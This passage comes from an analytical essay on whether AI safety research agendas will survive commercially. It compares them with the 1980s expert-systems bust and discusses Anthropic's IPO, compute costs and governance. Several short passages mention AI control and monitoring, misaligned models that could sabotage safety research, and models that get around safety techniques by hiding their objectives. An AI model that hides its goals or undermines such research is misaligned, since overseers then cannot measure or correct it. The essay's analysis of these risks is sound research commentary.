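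The companies' lack of interest also has more than one explanation. Such theory doesn't improve products, satisfy any law or help a manager judge whether next month's model is safe to release. Many researchers at the companies also doubted that theorems about ideal agents would apply to neural networks, which nobody designs from such principles. The companies never seriously funded the agenda, so they never had to explain dropping it. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Tom Everitt and colleagues there have used causal diagrams to study agents' incentives, and Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its world. Their theorem applies to trained systems as well as ideal ones, so a company that trains agents has more reason to care about it.

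## What the history predicts for safety agendas, and where the comparison fails

The five questions about the historical cases need some translation before they fit safety research. A safety agenda's "buyer" is usually another team in the same company, such as the managers who decide whether to release a model. The cheaper alternative may be a simpler method, or just waiting for a more capable model that no longer has the problem. Upkeep is the work of adapting a method to each new model. With those changes, the questions give these answers for six agendas in early December 2026:

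| Agenda | 1. Lead over cheaper methods | 2. Payers | 3. Upkeep | 4. Gain | 5. Other home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and constitution training | Kept | All the leading companies | Moderate: repeated for each model | Clear for helpfulness, less so for behaviour in new situations | Universities |
| Interpretability | Lost to simple probes in one important test | Companies, start-up investors, foundations | High for full explanations, low for probes | Clear in monitoring, hard to measure for full explanations | Universities and non-profits |
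| Capability testing | Kept | Companies, governments, foundations | High: stronger models need harder tests | Results feed into release decisions | Government institutes and non-profits |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Kept | Companies, out of product revenue | High: attackers and models change | Companies can count what they catch, but not what they miss | Weak: outsiders can't see the traffic |
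| Oversight of systems more capable than people | Not established | Companies, governments, foundations | Moderate | Hard to measure without known right answers | Universities and independent groups |
| Mathematical theories of agency | Not established | Mostly donors | Low: a proof stays valid | None that a product team can use yet | Universities and independent researchers |

These are judgements, and others might fill in several cells differently. Monitoring looks most like HNC's card-fraud business, because both offer a measurable gain to a user who needs them every day. Mathematical theories have the worst commercial prospects but cost very little to keep going, and low cost also helped neural networks survive in universities.

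### Predictions up to the end of 2028

The following predictions date from December 2026. In them, "the three companies" means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders could check each prediction using published plans, release reports or news of staff changes. A prediction does not count as a test if its outcome was already visible when it was made.

| Agenda | Prediction | Already visible? |
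|---|---|---|
| Preference and constitution training | At the end of 2027, all three companies still report training their newest models on preferences or written principles | Yes, so not a test |
| Interpretability | Through 2028, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind returns to complete explanation of a model as its interpretability team's main aim | No |
| Capability testing | At the end of 2027, all three companies still publish results of dangerous-capability tests with major new models | Yes, so not a test |
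| Capability testing | Through 2027, none of the three promises outside testers at least 30 days with every major model before release, unless a law requires it | No |
| Monitoring of deployed models | If one of the three cuts a tenth of its staff before the end of 2028, it keeps its monitoring work but closes or merges a team doing longer-term safety research | No |
| Oversight of systems more capable than people | Through 2028, none of the three publishes figures showing that this agenda gets 10 percent or more of its computing power | No |
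| Mathematical theories of agency | Through 2028, none of the three gives a theorem about ideal agents as a reason for releasing a model | Yes, so not a test |

Several of the real tests are easy to pass because the prediction is that companies won't do something they have little reason to do. The prediction about computing power would also come true if a company spent generously but kept the figures private.

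The monitoring prediction is more informative because two explanations of company behaviour lead to different predictions. If commercial usefulness decides what survives, a company short of money will protect the monitors its products rely on. If its leaders' fear of future systems decides, they should protect long-term research at least as much as those monitors. But we can only test this if a company makes a large cut in staff, which may not happen.

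Delaney and colleagues correctly predicted in 2024 that companies would take up control, which means trying to prevent a model from causing harm even if it has bad goals. Companies have since begun to monitor their AI systems with additional models and other tools, which is a form of control.

### Interpretability as a worked case

Some interpretability tools cost much more than others to keep current. A sparse autoencoder, which tries to split a model's activations into separate concepts, works only on the model it was trained on and closely related models. For a very different model, researchers have to train a new autoencoder and work out again which concept each of its directions represents. Training the Gemma Scope autoencoders took roughly 15 percent as much computing power as training their model. At that rate, a company that trained two $1 billion models a year would spend about $300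 million a year on new autoencoders.

A linear probe, which is only a weighted sum of activations, takes much less work to replace. Its training examples are text, so a company can feed them into a new model, record the new activations and calculate new weights. The examples remain useful after the old weights stop working, much as Lisp programs could move to ordinary workstations when Lisp machines disappeared.

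A new model design would make the difference larger. If a company replaced its transformers with text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly, researchers would have to rethink any tool that traces how a transformer builds its answer one token at a time. The makers of Lisp machines had a similar problem, since they had to keep paying for new designs out of a small market. A probe, by contrast, needs only activations and examples to learn from, and a diffusion model could supply both.

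Probes also have a steady user, because a company that serves millions of people needs to detect misuse every day. Its staff will notice if a detector starts to flag innocent requests. A full explanation of the model, by contrast, could be a year late without any product failing. Demand for probes could even increase if a new design led models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, since companies would then have to rely less on reading the text and more on activations.

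This leads to a more specific prediction. If one of the three companies changes the basic design of its main model before 2029, then within six months it will be using monitors that read the new model's activations, but it will take at least a year longer to publish concept-finding tools as complete as those it had for the old design. If the concept-finding tools came first, that would be strong evidence against the comparison with Lisp machines.

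One good objection is that AI systems can now train such tools and label the concepts, so upkeep may become much cheaper. Another is that a probe needs examples of what it is supposed to detect. HNC had them because cardholders reported fraud, but nobody has examples of a kind of deception that no model has yet shown. Complete explanation might reveal an unfamiliar danger, which is much of the reason for wanting it. Commercial pressure could therefore favor tools for known harms over research on unknown ones, even if the unknown ones turn out to be worse.

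### Plenty of cash, too little computing power

The AI companies of the 1980s failed when they ran out of cash, but Anthropic has a great deal of it. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, that the company's share offering raised $81 billion in November 2026, more than any earlier offering. About $79 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports a separate private sale of $26 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion before either sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public.

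These sums total about $236 billion, ignoring what the company spent in the meantime. The guessed $155 million spent worldwide each year on technical safety research is less than 0.1% of that.

Computing power is much harder to get. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This raises the real cost of safety experiments. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 under a long contract and $5 at short notice. A safety team that uses a million hours a month appears to cost $2 million, but the company has to pay $5 million to replace those hours for its customers. If there are no more chips to rent, the cost is whatever customers would have paid for those hours.

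Delaying a release is also expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If two extra weeks of testing delayed a new model and reduced revenue by a tenth during those weeks, the company would lose $260 million, more than the guessed annual cost of the whole safety field.

An agenda can therefore decline while its company prospers. Teknowledge's troubles were visible in layoffs and closed offices, but a safety team today might keep all its staff and still wait months for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. Counts of people and papers can miss that kind of decline.

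Researchers are scarce as well, but they were in the 1980s too. Senator recalls mid-1980s articles implying that AI scientists were rare enough to choose among many sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off sponsors the field later needed.

The difference in cash could also disappear. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. When Thinking Machines signed the ten-year lease that later helped ruin it, the total rent was 1.3 times its annual revenue.

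Anthropic's revenue, however, had grown twelvefold in a year. The commitments would average $45 billion a year over twenty years, less than it was already taking in. But Ortutay reports that $70 billion of the spending falls in the next 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can pay this from its cash. If its revenue then fell sharply, it would still owe the money for computers, and research without a paying user would be one of the few costs it could cut quickly.

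### Harm to people who aren't customers

A bank that bought HNC's software was mostly protecting its own money. Much of the benefit of AI safety would go to people who never bought anything from the AI company, such as potential victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic.

Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If there were a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion and wipe out the company, the expected loss would be $100 billion for the world but at most $17.5 billion for the shareholders. A safety programme that removed this risk for $50 billion would therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the shareholders.

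Insurance could correct some of this by charging riskier companies more. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because a company selling shares has to explain what its investors could lose.

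Law can make companies pay for some of this harm to outsiders, or require the research. It can also help when each company fears falling behind. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its competitors didn't, but would slow its development only if they slowed theirs too. A rule that made them all slow down would meet that condition.

An agenda that depends on a legal requirement effectively has one sponsor, the legislature. PlanPower lost its main customer when Congress changed the tax laws, and a legislature could just as easily repeal a testing requirement. In late 2026, however, the pressure was toward more regulation. Ortutay listed a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress among investors' worries.

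### AI that does the research

AI systems do a growing part of AI research, and OpenAI measured their progress in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

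The success rates varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, and at 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. By Amdahl's law, a project would go roughly 4.8 times as fast if AI did 79 percent of the work instantly, but only 1.3 times as fast if it did 25 percent. Both figures are overestimates, because somebody still has to find the failures.

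Capability testing should gain a lot, because much of it is running experiments and scoring the results. Mathematical theories of agency could gain more than one would expect from their commercial prospects. A computer can check a proof, so a few researchers with little money could get much further than before, though they would still have to decide which definitions of an agent are worth studying. Oversight of systems more capable than people should gain less, since its central difficulty is that nobody can easily check the systems' answers.

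OpenAI expects this kind of automation to help with safety, and wrote in an earlier post from September that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. But the same agents also make research on more capable models cheaper, so safety's share of the total needn't rise. The agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that rate, the guessed $250,000 annual cost of a safety researcher would pay for about eleven days of agent use.

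Automated research also creates a danger that had no counterpart in the 1980s, because AI models, unlike Lisp machines, might have goals that lead them to sabotage their owner's work. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that research. This gives the company another reason to pay for monitoring. Its safety policy also adds requirements when AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Rijo reported on 3 November that Anthropic expected to reach that point soon, and a week later the company said it had done so.

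### What public shareholders can change

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must therefore balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

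The duty allows directors to fund safety at shareholders' expense, but it doesn't set an amount. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. In a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed that concern against the price. Gadinis argues in his own article, *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

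Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders who dislike the safety budget therefore can't replace the directors.

The trust is harder to assess because, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out, the agreement governing it isn't public. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic has also changed the stated purpose, which in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Both versions are too broad to protect a particular research agenda.

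Shareholders can still influence Anthropic by selling. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares to raise $50 billion at $83 a share, and 1.2 billion at half that price. Symbolics's investors had this kind of influence when the company dropped its plan to run Lisp on cheap Intel processors.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of Anthropic's legal form. No such discount was obvious in November, when Anthropic sold its shares above the expected range of $70 to $78 and the price rose further on the first day. But nobody knows how investors would have valued an ordinary company with the same business, and these investors bought during a boom.

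Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the people who can pause a release could still do so after the company missed a revenue target. That situation hasn't arisen yet, but Anthropic did accept one large cost before the offering. By Nolan's account, it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. This shows the company's leaders will give up some sales on principle. But they were defending limits on how customers use the product, and they may find it easier to give up a research team with no public profile.

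The offering could also create new funders outside the company. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If the pledge means 5 percent of the whole company, it was worth about $87 billion after the first day of trading, more than 500 times the guessed annual cost of technical safety research. Much of it may go to other causes. Until the fund sells its shares, its value depends on Anthropic's share price, so it could shrink just as Anthropic cuts its own research. Safety groups that relied on FTX's money have already seen such wealth disappear quickly.

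### Will commerce protect safety research?

There is a good argument that the market will support safety research, because customers can't let AI agents work alone unless they trust them. Suppose an agent does a job that saves a customer $200 but has a 2 percent chance of doing $10,000 in damage. The expected damage is also $200, so the agent is worthless to that customer. If safety research cuts the chance to half a percent, the agent is worth up to $150 a job. Agents can cause more damage as they do more without supervision, so demand for this research should grow with the models' abilities.

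Anthropic's customers are also large enough to insist on safety. Rijo reports that about 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, and companies of that size can run their own tests. The AI companies share an interest in avoiding disasters too. Senator warns that a serious accident would probably lead to heavy regulation and end much of the funding for AI. On this view, safety research helps to sell something that thousands of businesses already use, an advantage that expert-system shells lacked.

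The opposite argument is that these same customers will pay to avoid damage to themselves if they can see it, but not to protect strangers or to prevent a problem that first appears in a model three years from now. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. If the developer can't measure this, customers can hardly reward it for doing better.

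Competition makes this worse. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that competition, including from less restricted Chinese models, could lead American companies to rethink their own restrictions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and believes it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company in that position has reason to use every spare chip to improve its next model. It could keep its safety staff and publish their papers, but give the staff too little computing power and time to affect a release.

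The first argument is convincing for monitoring, capability testing and much of preference training, where customers or managers soon notice a failure. It is weaker for oversight of systems more capable than people. In the hypothetical example, the customer knew the chance of damage. When nobody knows it, agents that only seem safe can sell just as well as safe ones, and they usually cost less to make.

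### Lessons from the expert-systems bust

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the language-model boom and draws three lessons for AI researchers. They should be careful about what they promise, expect their technology to end up as one component of larger systems, and start from a user's problem instead of looking for a use for their technique.

Safety researchers have reason to take the first lesson seriously, because sponsors may remember OpenAI's four-year plan for superalignment and Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability when researchers next ask for money. The second lesson fits interpretability well, because probes have become a small part of the systems that catch misuse.

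The third is good advice for a company but risky for a whole field. AT&T in effect followed this advice when it stopped developing LeCun's neural networks after the cheque reader went to another company. Researchers who followed it strictly in 1996 would have dropped neural networks, which had few paying uses for years afterwards. The same advice could lead researchers to drop work on overseeing systems more capable than people, because the main users of that work will exist only if such systems do.

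Senator also describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology disappoints people and the money disappears, as it did with expert systems. In "realism", expectations fall slowly until people understand what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

He hopes for realism. He also notes that this boom is much larger, with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, compared with an estimated $1 billion in 1985. Some of the world's richest companies now make specialised AI hardware, whereas Lisp machines came mostly from small companies. He cites as a warning a finding that 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue since then makes a collapse for lack of useful applications much less likely than it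 was for expert systems. Share prices could still fall a long way if investors have paid too much.

Each ending would put different safety agendas at risk. After disillusionment, companies would cut their research and foundations that hold AI shares would have less to give, so even agendas with several funders could lose most of them at once. Under realism, companies would keep testing and monitoring their models as a routine part of making software, but might see little need to prepare for systems more capable than people. An explosion would bring plenty of money and make that preparation urgent, but leave very little time for it.
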